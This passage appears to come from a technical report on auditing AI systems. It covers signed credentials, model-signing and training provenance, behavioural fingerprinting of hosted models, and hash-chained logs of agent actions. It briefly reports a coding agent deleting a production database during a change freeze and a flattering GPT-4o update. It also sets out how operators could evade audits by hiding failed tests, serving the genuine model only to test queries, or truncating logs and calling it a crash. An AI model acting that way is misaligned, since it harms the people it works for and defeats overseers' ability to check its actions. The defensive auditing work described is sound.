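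The first convention concerns vocabulary. The gender check gave three different ratios for the same loans, depending on the choice of groups and favourable outcome. A shared vocabulary for fairness tests could require the issuer to state both choices. But anyone may publish a vocabulary, and two test houses could define the same ratio differently. UNTP's *Verifiable Credentials*, part of a United Nations specification for trade documents, warns that one party's credentials may not be understandable or verifiable by another. It recommends keeping the set of technical options as narrow as is practical. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that W3C's specification for automatically checking the structure of credentials is complete but not yet a full standard, because it lacks two independent implementations.

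Credentials also have a standard place for the expiry date and the status entry. With only a signed file, an auditor would have to know where the test house announces corrections, and the test house might not announce them.

The format makes evidence easier to share between organisations, since each recipient can check it with its own software. The bank usually wraps the credential in a presentation, a short-lived package for one recipient that may combine credentials from several issuers. Presentations are not meant for long storage, so an auditor who may have to defend a conclusion years later should keep the credentials themselves. W3C is also drafting a way to protect old credentials whose signing keys may no longer be secure, for example because of quantum computers. Issuers would publish lists of compact fingerprints of the credentials they have issued.

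None of this tells the auditor whether the claim is true. Sporny and colleagues leave that judgement to the verifier.

### Nikon's valid signatures on false photographs

A genuine signing device can certify something false, as Nikon learnt in 2025. In late August it released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image comes from. C2PA uses a different format from W3C credentials, but it also relies on an issuer's certificates and on signatures that others can check.

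Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later put an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into a Nikon image file and used that file in a multiple exposure, which the camera signed. He used his own camera and the certificate Nikon had issued to it, without stealing a key or breaking the cryptography.

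Nikon suspended the service and emailed customers to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. It warned that the credentials on those images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance", according to PetaPixel, which quotes the email. The warning also covered genuine photographs, because Nikon withdrew the certificates of all cameras, not only Horshack's.

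The forgeries still passed verification after the withdrawal. PetaPixel reported that the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, and that Horshack's images failed only when someone turned that check on. heise online's *Photo news* also noted that other verification sites still accepted the falsified images. An auditor should therefore ask whether the verification software checks the status list, and what it does when the list is unavailable.

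A test house could repeat Nikon's mistake with the credit-scoring checks. If it automatically signed whatever results file Venturalítica's software produced, the bank could enter a favourable number of its own into the software and receive a genuine credential for it.

### Showing the passes and withholding the failure

W3C designed verifiable credentials with personal privacy in mind. Someone proving they have a degree should not also have to reveal their date of birth. Selective disclosure lets the holder show some claims from a credential and hide the rest, while the verifier can still check the issuer's signature.

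One common method uses salted hashes. The issuer adds a random value, the salt, to each claim, hashes each combination and signs the list of hashes. The holder then reveals the chosen claims with their salts. The verifier hashes each pair and checks that the result is in the signed list. The salts prevent the verifier from working out the hidden claims by hashing likely values. Another method, BBS signatures, lets the holder derive a new proof that covers only the revealed claims. Alkhraishi and colleagues report that the W3C specification for BBS signatures is waiting for the Internet Engineering Task Force to finish the underlying scheme.

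Selective disclosure is useful for people but a problem for audits. Someone with a driving licence usually wants to show it, but a bank has good reason to hide a failed test result. In the credit-scoring test, four of the five checks passed and the age check failed. The bank could reveal the four passes and hide the failure, and everything it showed would verify. If the test house issued a separate credential for each check, the bank wouldn't need selective disclosure, because it could withhold the credential for the age check.

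The auditor can't reliably spot the omission by counting hashes. The auditor may see five hashes and only four revealed claims, but the fifth hash may be a dummy, which issuers can add to conceal how many claims there are. Allott describes TAIBOM as many signed fragments without a central database, so the auditor also has no single place to look for a result that the bank has left out.

A required list of controls would catch this omission. The auditor or regulator writes the list before the tests, and in this case it would include all five checks. The software then looks for a valid result for each item and treats a missing result as a failure. The bank should not write the list, because it could leave out the age check.

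The test house can help by putting all five results in one credential. As the issuer, it decides which claims the holder may hide, so it can require disclosure of every verdict and let the bank withhold only confidential details, such as the address of the evidence file.

The list must also specify the boundary between young and old, the loan file and the version of the metric's code for each test. Otherwise the bank could try several boundaries and present the most favourable result under the right control number. Even with these conditions fixed, the bank could fail at one test house and then ask a second to test a cleaned-up file. The auditor would need to know about both engagements, but the second test house's credential will not record the first engagement unless the auditor requires it to.

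### Who vouches for the issuer

The bank's own data team could issue a credential with the same fields as the test house's, and it would verify just as well. TechWorks suggests that customers might trust a claim from the service provider less than one from a reputable independent test house. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends the same principle for signed claims in general. Organisations can set a policy to accept attestations only from certain identities.

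Self-issued claims are still useful. The data team knows which file it used for training and may be the only party that can say so. But the bank benefits if the age check passes, so an auditor should either want an outside issuer for that result or recompute it.

Someone then has to decide which test houses are competent. *Verifiable RAI Credential*, a design guide for responsible AI (RAI) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, assigns the role of issuer to trusted authorities such as government agencies or leading companies in the industry. Users who trust the authority extend that trust to the AI system. CSIRO acknowledges that organisations may obtain a credential once and then forget about it. Its suggestion that leading companies act as issuers also deserves some suspicion, since they may supply or compete with the firms they assess.

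Alkhraishi and colleagues describe Recognized Entities, a draft W3C format for accreditation that lets one organisation state that it recognises another for a particular task, such as assessing conformance to a specific standard. An accreditation body could recognise the test house for fairness tests on credit data, and the auditor's software could check that recognition before accepting the result. Recognition for one task would not carry over to another, so a laboratory accredited for electrical safety could not use that status to support a fairness result.

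Someone must also recognise the accreditation body, so the chain of recognition has to end with a list that the auditor has chosen or that the law prescribes. An accredited test house can still make mistakes, such as using the wrong column of a spreadsheet. Recognition gives the auditor a reason to expect competent work and someone to complain to when the work is bad.

### "Trusted" does not mean secure

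Safronov and colleagues use "trusted" in TAIBOM's name to mean that a system follows a defined model of trust, under the assumption that the data providers, signing authorities and signing infrastructure are trustworthy. They warn that the word does not imply complete security.

The TAIBOM paper also leaves the recall of bad components to future work. Suppose someone discovers that the loan file contains fabricated borrowers. The test house can use the W3C status list to revoke its own credential, and TAIBOM's links show which weights came from the file and which running systems use those weights. But other organisations may have signed claims about those weights and systems, and the paper does not specify who must tell them or how quickly they must withdraw their claims.

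The evidence for TAIBOM is still thin. The paper passed peer review for a workshop in October 2025 and comes with an open toolkit. For the evaluation, the authors themselves compared TAIBOM's features with those of model cards, which are developers' own descriptions of their models, and of two existing formats for bills of materials. They did not measure how often the system detects tampering, how much work it creates for developers, or whether it helps outside auditors reach better conclusions.

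Neither the paper nor the report of Allott's talk mentions a company that uses TAIBOM in production. Safronov and colleagues list integration with standard development tools as future work. Allott's remaining tasks include agreeing on labels that different organisations can use and getting buyers to ask for them in procurement.

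## AIBoMGen and model signing: tying evidence to the right model

TAIBOM's links depend on the honesty of whoever signs them. A bank that trains its credit-scoring model on one loan file can sign a link to a cleaner file, and every signature will still verify. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, address this by moving the training to a platform that the model's creator does not control. The platform runs the training job, records its inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials for the resulting model.

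The team works at Ghent University and the research institute imec. Its software is a proof of concept and is not meant for production use. The paper suggests that a public consumer protection agency could one day back such a platform.

### One training job, step by step

Suppose the bank wants a small neural network to score loans. AIBoMGen could train it, because it handles classification and regression on tables and images with TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. The job would go like this:

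1. The bank's engineer logs in and uploads the loan file, a starting model and settings such as the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The interface accepts files and settings but no scripts.
2. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, which is a program on the platform's own machines. The worker downloads the files.
3. The worker trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
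4. It computes SHA-256 hashes of the data, the finished model, the metrics and the other files, and signs a list of them.
5. It writes a bill of materials in the standard CycloneDX format, with a reference to that list, and signs this too.
6. It puts everything into storage where only the platform can write. The engineer can then download the model with its papers.

Only the platform holds the private key, so the bank can't sign a false record, and it can't attach one training run's record to another model or later swap the weights or the loan file without detection.

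But the bank still chooses the inputs. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that their platform, like TAIBOM, does not detect harmful examples that were in the data from the start. The bank could also do its main training outside the platform, upload the result as the starting model and have the platform train it for one more epoch on clean loan data. The record would correctly list the starting model's hash but would not show which loans that model was trained on. Or the bank could run twenty jobs and publish the record for only the best one.

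The verifier also has to trust the platform, because its operator can sign anything and an attacker who breaks out of the container might falsify a record before the platform signs it. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the platform's own code to the bill of materials, which does not currently contain one. They also suggest that each organisation could hold its own signing key in a production version. That seems a mistake, because a bank with its own key could sign records of training that never happened.

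Generating the bill of materials takes little time compared with training. With 5 epochs, training took 13.1 seconds on average and the bill of materials took 0.39 seconds, or 2.9 per cent of the total. With 100 epochs, training took 230.8 seconds and the bill of materials took 0.38 seconds, or 0.2 per cent. The tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so these figures don't show how long it would take to generate a bill of materials for a model of several hundred gigabytes.

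The evidence on security is weaker. According to the abstract, evaluations show that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all files. But the security evaluation consists of arguments about classes of attack and the defences against them, and does not report how many manipulations the team tried or how many the platform caught.

### How signed statements join up

AIBoMGen's signed list is a "link" file in an older in-toto format. It names the materials that went into a step and the products that came out. The newer format can carry claims of any kind. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a statement three main parts:

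- **Subject:** one or more files, each with a hash and, optionally, a name.
- **Predicate type:** an address that identifies the kind of claim, such as a training record or a test result.
- **Predicate:** the claim itself, in the fields that this type defines.

A predicate can mention the hashes of other files, and those files can be the subjects of other statements. This is how separate statements form a graph. For the credit-scoring model it might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

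| Statement | Signer | Subject | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | Test house | Loan file 7c1e | Disparate impact 0.286, fail |
| Training run | Training platform | Weights a94f | Loan file 7c1e, settings |
| Accuracy test | Test house | Weights a94f | Test file 03bd, score |
| Publication | Bank | Weights a94f, settings file 5e20 | None |

The auditor hashes the weights on the bank's server, gets a94f and looks for statements with that hash as their subject. The auditor then follows the training run to loan file 7c1e, and from there to the failed age check.

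Without the statement about the training run, the other three are still valid, but nothing connects the age check to the weights, so the loan file could belong to any model. The Coalition for Secure AI expects such gaps because suppliers differ in how much they sign, and it recommends that tools preserve whatever partial verification is possible. That is sensible if the tool also reports the gap. In this case, the auditor would have to write that nobody has shown which data trained these weights.

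An auditor can detect only some omissions, because later statements refer to earlier ones and not the reverse. If the training record mentions 7c1e and no statement about that file exists, the auditor can tell that something is missing. But the auditor can't tell that someone has withheld a failed accuracy test, because neither the weights nor the training record mentions tests that came afterwards.

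In-toto ignores file names when it matches subjects, and if a statement gives several kinds of hash for one file, a match on any of them is enough. A verifier who still accepts MD5, an old function for which attackers can produce collisions, could therefore accept the wrong file even though the SHA-256 hashes differ. Accurate statements about the same model can also fail to match. The Coalition suggests giving a model with many files a single root hash, but a test report that uses the root hash will not match a training record that lists the files one by one unless the software can compute the root.

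AIBoMGen doesn't build graphs of this kind yet. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave the linking of several bills of materials to future work.

### Signing a model under a name

The bank's publication statement, the last row of the table, already has its own specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The paper's four authors work for Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

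A language model usually comes as a folder with several weight files, a settings file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It puts the signature in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of the project's software, describes the manifest as an in-toto statement whose subjects are pairs of file path and hash. The signature currently covers only who published which files, but the developers want to add model cards and similar information later.

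A publisher can sign with an ordinary long-term key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious models. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, avoids this by using each key only briefly:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, and the publisher logs in to an existing account, for instance with Google or an employer.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account and expires within minutes.
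3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. It enters the signature in a public log called Rekor.

The certificate has long expired by the time a customer checks the model, but the log entry shows that the signature was made during the minutes when the certificate was valid. A publisher can also search the log for signatures in its name that it never made, as with the logs of website certificates. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this design makes keys much easier to manage and signatures easier to audit.

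The customer has to specify whose signature they expect, because otherwise the check shows only that somebody signed the model. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models tell users to check that the signer's identity is Granite.Preview@ibm.com and that the login service is IBM's own.

Several large publishers now sign their models. The Coalition reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries an OMS signature. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs each model automatically during upload. This is convenient, but if an insider replaced the weights between training and upload, the signature would cover the replacement weights. The Coalition therefore recommends one signature at the end of training and another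 at publication.

Fewer organisations check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, found that enforcing a check at download is still manual work. Red Hat has a tool that can run the check before a model starts, but an administrator has to label the programs it applies to.

### Harmless changes and invisible ones

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use quantised copies, which store each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen. A good copy behaves almost like the original, but its hash is different, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. A third party usually makes the copy and can sign it, but that signature does not connect it to the original.

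An auditor could repeat the conversion and compare the results. To find out how often this is possible, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained such files, 148 came with retrievable source material. None recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. By their strict rule, nobody could verify any of them from recorded information. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment.

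Liu and Tsai got more encouraging results when they tried the conversions themselves. For four repositories, the information on the model cards was not enough to reproduce any of the main four-bit files. When they added a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, 7 of 8 files matched byte for byte on ordinary PC processors. The compiler setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds, and a difference in the last digit can change which numbers the converter stores. With one fixed setting, all the tested machines produced the same file, and the model's prediction error (its perplexity) rose by only 0.06 per cent. This is a preprint with a small trial, but it suggests that people who convert models could make many copies checkable by adding a few lines of documentation. Another option would be protected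 hardware that signs a record of which program converted which file.

Quantisation changes a model's hash while its behaviour stays nearly the same. An AI system's behaviour can also change without any change to the model's hash. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists system prompts (standing instructions to the model), document retrieval, tools, safety filters, sampling settings and serving software among the parts of a hosted AI system that can affect a test result. If a provider switches off the filter that stops a hospital's chatbot from recommending drug doses, every weight file keeps its hash, but last month's safety test no longer describes the system in use.

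A signed manifest can include the prompt and the settings as files. A filter that runs as a separate service is harder to include, because another team or company may update it without changing the model's folder.

### Auditors who see only an interface

Many auditors never get a model file to hash because they can only use the model through a company's API, the interface through which programs send it text and receive text back. They can't rely on the model's name to identify the version they are testing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, then reversed it within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it the week before could not tell whether their results still applied.

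OpenAI offered a more precise identifier called system_fingerprint, a code that came with each answer and identified the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis tested it from March to May 2026. They repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six model names, with all settings constant, and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code for each name accounted for at most 18.8 per cent of its answers. Even dated names, which OpenAI documents as fixed versions, returned dozens of codes. A new code may only reflect different hardware, but the auditor can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated.

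The remaining way to identify a model is by its behaviour. Behavioural fingerprinting means asking a model many questions, recording the pattern of its answers and comparing that pattern with a reference. Hashes are also called fingerprints, but this method gives a probability rather than an exact match.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing randomly. Asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks (numbers, letters, colours, animals, a coin flip and so on) in four languages, usually repeating each task thirty times per language, or fifteen times for expensive models. Collecting all 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

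For each combination, Bruckner compares two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2,

where p and q are the shares of each answer. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. If one model always calls heads and another calls heads half the time, the divergence is 0.31. The distance between two models is the average over all combinations. An auditor collects reference answers from a source they trust, questions the suspect service and accepts its claim if the distance is below a threshold.

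To measure the method's error rates, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves. The median distance was 0.140 between halves from the same model and 0.463 between halves from different models. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the method rejected 7.3 per cent of true claims and accepted 7.3 per cent of false ones. With only eight combinations, or about 120 questions, both error rates were 10.6 per cent.

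An error rate of 7.3 per cent is too high to justify an accusation. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 services and 50 of them secretly run another model. The method would catch about 46 of those, but it would also flag about 69 honest services, so most alarms would be false. The method works better as a low-effort way to choose which services to examine more closely.

The conditions also favoured the method, because the two halves came from the same collection period and the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared the same model at different providers, the median distance rose to 0.227. The chance that a same-model pair looked closer than a pair of different models fell from 97.1 to 88.0 per cent. Ten of the 34 provider pairs lay further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. Bruckner writes that these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, but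 that overstates the result, because the closest 5 per cent are not typical. He rightly adds that approved quantisation or an update could explain such cases. He did not measure how fingerprints change over many months, and he excluded models that always reason before they answer. The study is a preprint by one author.

*DistDNA* (2026) reports better results with longer answers of up to 128 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one). It identified the right service among 106 candidates in 208 of 212 trials (98.1 per cent). The correct service was always among the candidates, which made the task easier in one respect than an audit where the model may not be in any reference collection.

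A provider that recognises the test questions can also cheat by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner responds that the questions are ordinary and that auditors can reword them endlessly, but he has not yet tested whether rewording leaves the fingerprint intact. Ristea and Mavroudis are more sceptical. They think fingerprints can reveal unintended changes but cannot prove a model's identity if the provider has tuned a new system to give the old answers.

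All these methods need a trustworthy reference. An auditor who tests a model before its release can collect one during the test and sign it together with the test report. The questions needed to collect it would cost about 21 cents at Bruckner's prices. After the release, the auditor can ask the public service the same kind of questions, and a close match would make it likely that the service is running the same weights. The comparison would not reveal a missing safety filter, because Bruckner leaves refusals out of the fingerprint to keep it stable when providers change their safety layers.

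## Agent Flight Recorder: hash-chained logs of what an agent did

An auditor can use a matching fingerprint to identify which model a service probably runs, but not what an agent built on that model did. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes. An investigator would need to know which command the agent ran, whether it was checked against a safety rule and whether a person approved it. The company that operates the agent usually owns the log, and it may have the most to hide.

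*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for such disputes. It intercepts an agent's tool calls, writes a chained entry for each and regularly publishes a hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The paper is a preprint, and the software is a prototype of about 1,500 lines. Two of the three authors work at an institute for cryptoeconomics, which may explain their choice of a blockchain. The paper concedes that parties who have already agreed on an auditor may be better off with a timestamping service or a transparency log.

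### What goes into an entry

Each entry has eight parts. The table compares them with *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a standard proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for the same kind of log.

| Part | In the database case | Nearest field in Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Type and details of the action (required) |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, with their verdicts and version | Outcome, such as "denied" (required) |
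| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what they saw | Human override (optional) |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | Hash of the parameters (required for tool calls) |
| Effects | What the command deleted, or an error | Hash of the response (required for tool responses) |
| Context | Documents the agent had used, and whether it was working in test or production | Hash of the input (optional) |
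| Code | Hashes of the agent's program and tools | The agent's version number (required) |
| Delegation | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | The agent that receives the task (required for delegations) |

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because the form of that reasoning varies between providers, it may contain private material, and some contracts forbid logging it. An auditor can therefore see what the agent proposed but not why.

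Sharif's draft has twelve required fields. Those not in the table cover identifiers, the time, a trust level, links to the previous record and a "record phase", showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The phase matters because a refusal logged only afterwards does not prove that anything stopped the action. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires one record before any change to an outside system and expects another after it. The Flight Recorder puts the proposal and its effects in a single entry, which it can't complete until the action is over.

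The draft is far from being a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and this one has a single author, Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI. The IETF's status page for the first version listed it as an individual submission, with no sign that a working group had adopted it. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

Separate fields make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched plain text logs for a particular safety check and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's policy field returned only the relevant one. But they planted the incident and wrote the searches themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well investigators would do on a real case.

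### Checking a four-entry chain

The recorder converts each entry to an agreed form, hashes it and stores the hash in the next entry:

prev_i = H(e_{i−1}),

where H is SHA-256 and e_{i−1} is the whole previous entry, including its own link. Here is a short log of the database case, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Link to previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
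| 1 | Agent opens a request to remove old test data | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Policy check: deletion in production needs approval | 3fa1 | 8c07 |
| 3 | Agent deletes the customer table in production | 8c07 | d25e |
| 4 | Agent reports that the task is complete | d25e | 61b9 |

No entry contains 61b9, because nothing follows entry 4. Suppose that an outside party noted that hash as a checkpoint, and that somebody later tampers with the log:

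| Change | Check of the log alone | Comparison with the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 to read "approved" | **Fails:** entry 3 still contains 8c07 | Not needed |
| Delete entry 3 | **Fails:** number 3 is missing and entry 4 contains d25e instead of 8c07 | Not needed |
| Cut off entry 4 | Passes | **Fails:** the log ends in d25e |
| Edit entry 2, recompute every later link and sign again | Passes | **Fails:** the log ends in a different hash |

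A check can fail at a different record from the one that was altered. Under Sharif's procedure, the edit to entry 2 produces a break at record 3. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls and stores each row's own hash as well as the link, so its check can distinguish an altered row from a wrong link or a missing number.

A guilty operator would also cut off entry 3 so that the log ends before the deletion, and the remaining two entries would still pass. Sharif tries to prevent this with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash over the whole session. If the closing record is missing, monitoring software should add one that gives a crash as the cause, so an operator could easily disguise a deliberate cut as a crash.

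The last row of the table assumes that the tamperer holds the signing key. Without signatures, anyone who can write to the log can rewrite all of it. The Flight Recorder paper describes no signatures on individual entries, so the log's protection against a full rewrite comes from the published hashes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four attacks at ten positions each in a log of 10,000 entries. Forking a log means continuing it in two different ways from the same point.

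| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry. Adding Merkle trees fixed this, because the recorder had already stored a hash of every entry when it sealed the batch. However, an attacker who controls the machine could change the stored hashes and rebuild the tree undetected, unless its root had already been saved elsewhere. There were no false alarms, but the paper's "100%" detection figure comes from a single run that tested ten positions per attack.

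### How long the window stays open

The recorder groups entries into batches called epochs, typically of 100. It builds a Merkle tree over each batch, takes the root M_t and combines it with the result for the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}).

It publishes the 32 bytes of R_t, together with a hash of the previous value. The links between batches reveal a missing batch.

Until the recorder publishes a batch, the operator or an intruder can rewrite it freely. Smaller batches shorten this window but cost more. The figures below are for 100,000 entries at one entry per second, on Ethereum itself and on a cheaper network that settles its transactions there:

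| Entries per checkpoint | Window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar amounts are projections, calculated by measuring how much computation each of 100 transactions used on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices. The window also depends on how busy the agent is. If a batch closes only after 100 entries and the agent stops for the night after 60, those 60 stay open until morning. It would be sensible to close batches at fixed times as well. Another Internet-Draft, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), gives hourly and daily checkpoints as examples. A daily checkpoint could leave an operator most of a day to alter the log after an accident.

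An operator can also delay a checkpoint on purpose, so someone outside has to watch for late ones. The verifier still has to learn from the operator which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, even though "Agent Flight Recorder" presents the blockchain as a way to avoid agreeing on a trusted party beforehand. An operator with two accounts could show different logs to different customers. The paper does not experimentally compare the system with timestamping services or signed digests.

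The recorder itself adds little overhead. The median entry took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. The abstract presents these totals as what the system "adds", but the actual additions are about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was sealing a batch and signing the blockchain transaction. These tests used simulated tool calls on one computer. On 38 real events from a coding agent, the recorder added about 14 microseconds per event.

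### Keys that protect the past from an intruder

Schneier and Kelsey's log replaces and destroys its key after every entry, so older entries stay protected even if an intruder steals the current key. This property is called forward security. In simplified form, the machine computes a code for entry j with a secret key k_j and derives the next key as

k_{j+1} = H(k_j).

An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only k_4. The intruder can use it to write a false entry 4, but changing entry 2 would require k_2, and it isn't feasible to reverse the hash function to get k_2 from k_4. A trusted party who has kept k_1 can derive all the keys and check the codes.

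The method assumes that the machine destroys its old keys. A dishonest company can copy k_1 when it installs the logger, derive every later key from it and rewrite the log with valid codes. Nobody can prove that no copy exists. Forward security therefore helps protect an honest company's log against intruders, but an auditor who distrusts the company needs checkpoints that the company cannot retract. Even these checkpoints don't help the auditor detect an entry that was already false when the company wrote it.

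The Flight Recorder relies on published hashes instead of changing keys. Its encryption keys lack forward security because they all derive from one master secret. An intruder who finds that secret can decrypt every stored payload, however old.

### Decisions whose records a crash can erase

A program often hands a new record to the operating system, which holds it in memory and writes it to disk a moment later. If the power fails in between, the record is lost even though the action happened. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, studies this problem with a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which checks requests to an AI system against a policy and records each decision. Beshane argues that software cannot guarantee a record will survive a crash if it releases the decision before saving the record.

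With each decision, RuntimeGuard sends the caller a signed receipt that contains the record's sequence number and states whether the record had reached storage. In the two synchronised modes, RuntimeGuard sends the receipt only after the operating system reports that it has saved the record.

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second | Record guaranteed to survive a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
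| Policy check without a record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million | No record |
| Buffered (record may still be in memory) | 142 microseconds | 27,193 | No |
| Data synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 | Yes, if the disk works as documented |
| Data and file information synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 | Yes, on the same condition |

These figures are medians of 20 runs on an Apple M4 Pro with four workers and 2,048-byte prompts. Waiting for the disk raised the median request time to 16 milliseconds, about 113 times as long as in buffered mode. Most of that time was spent in a queue, because the software saves records one at a time to keep them in order. Requests took about 4 milliseconds with one worker and about 32 with eight, while the combined rate stayed near 243 requests per second.

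A 4-millisecond delay is easily tolerable for an agent that calls a tool every few seconds, but too long for a service that handles thousands of requests per second, at least with this design. The Flight Recorder takes 48 microseconds, which suggests that it doesn't wait for the disk, and its paper reports no crash tests. The final entries before a crash, which an investigator will usually want most, may therefore be missing.

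After a crash, RuntimeGuard discards an incomplete last record but refuses to open a log in which a complete record is damaged or a record number is missing. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second. If a write fails, RuntimeGuard stops accepting requests, whereas NovaFabric by default logs the recorder error and lets the agent continue, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains. An agent that pays invoices should probably stop when its recorder fails, but one that drafts emails for a person to check can continue.

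A caller who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record, so the receipt works as a checkpoint for that entry. But Beshane excludes some attacks from the guarantee, such as an operator restoring an older copy of the entire log, or signing two versions when no outsider can compare them. The guarantee also covers only one machine, so a broken disk could still destroy the whole log. Beshane reports that an earlier paper on RuntimeGuard claimed performance that the released software did not reproduce. The new study fixes its main test conditions in advance and records hashes of its code and raw results.

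### Deleting data without breaking the chain

Agents' logs can contain names, medical notes and private messages, which European data protection law may require a company to erase. If the chain covered that text directly, erasing it would look like tampering. So the Flight Recorder splits each event into a payload, which holds the full content and is encrypted and stored separately, and a small record, which holds the time, the tool's name and the payload's hash. Only the records enter the chain, so every link and published hash still verifies after the operator deletes a payload.

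The same separation lets an operator show an auditor selected payloads. The recorder derives a key for each epoch t from its master secret, and from that a key for each event i:

K_t = HKDF(master, t), k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i),

where HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys that nobody can feasibly reverse. To open three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three event keys. The auditor decrypts those payloads, hashes them and compares the results with the records, but cannot work out any other key. Someone who obtains K_t, for instance through a court order, can read the whole epoch. The auditor, not the operator, should choose which payloads to open, after seeing all the records.

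Companies sometimes erase encrypted data by destroying its key. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying k_{t,i} is not enough, because the operator can derive it again from K_t. By their formula, the operator can also derive K_t from the master secret, so destroying both keys is not enough while the master secret exists. Deleting the encrypted payload and its backups is safer.

Suppose the operator has erased the payload of entry 3. The auditor can still see when a database tool ran, and that it ran between the policy check and the final report, but not whether it deleted test data or the customer table. If the database supplier has a copy of the payload, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log, as Kamimura suggests for logs that store only hashes. Without a copy, the auditor can't work out from the hash what happened unless the content is easy to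 guess.

Beshane notes that hashing doesn't keep easily guessed data confidential. As with credentials, salts solve this privacy problem if the company erases them along with the payload. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether their method of erasure satisfies European law.

Sharif's draft instead replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for the deletion and the original type of action. The tombstone's own hash doesn't match the next record's link, so the tombstone also stores the original record's hash, which the verifier accepts instead. The link protects that hash but not the text around it, so an operator could later change the reason or the action type without breaking the chain. An operator could also turn an embarrassing record into a tombstone and cite data protection as the reason. Kodathala's gateway handles this better by erasing only the encrypted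 payload, keeping the row and its hash, and adding an entry to the chain to record the erasure.

### Actions that never reach the recorder

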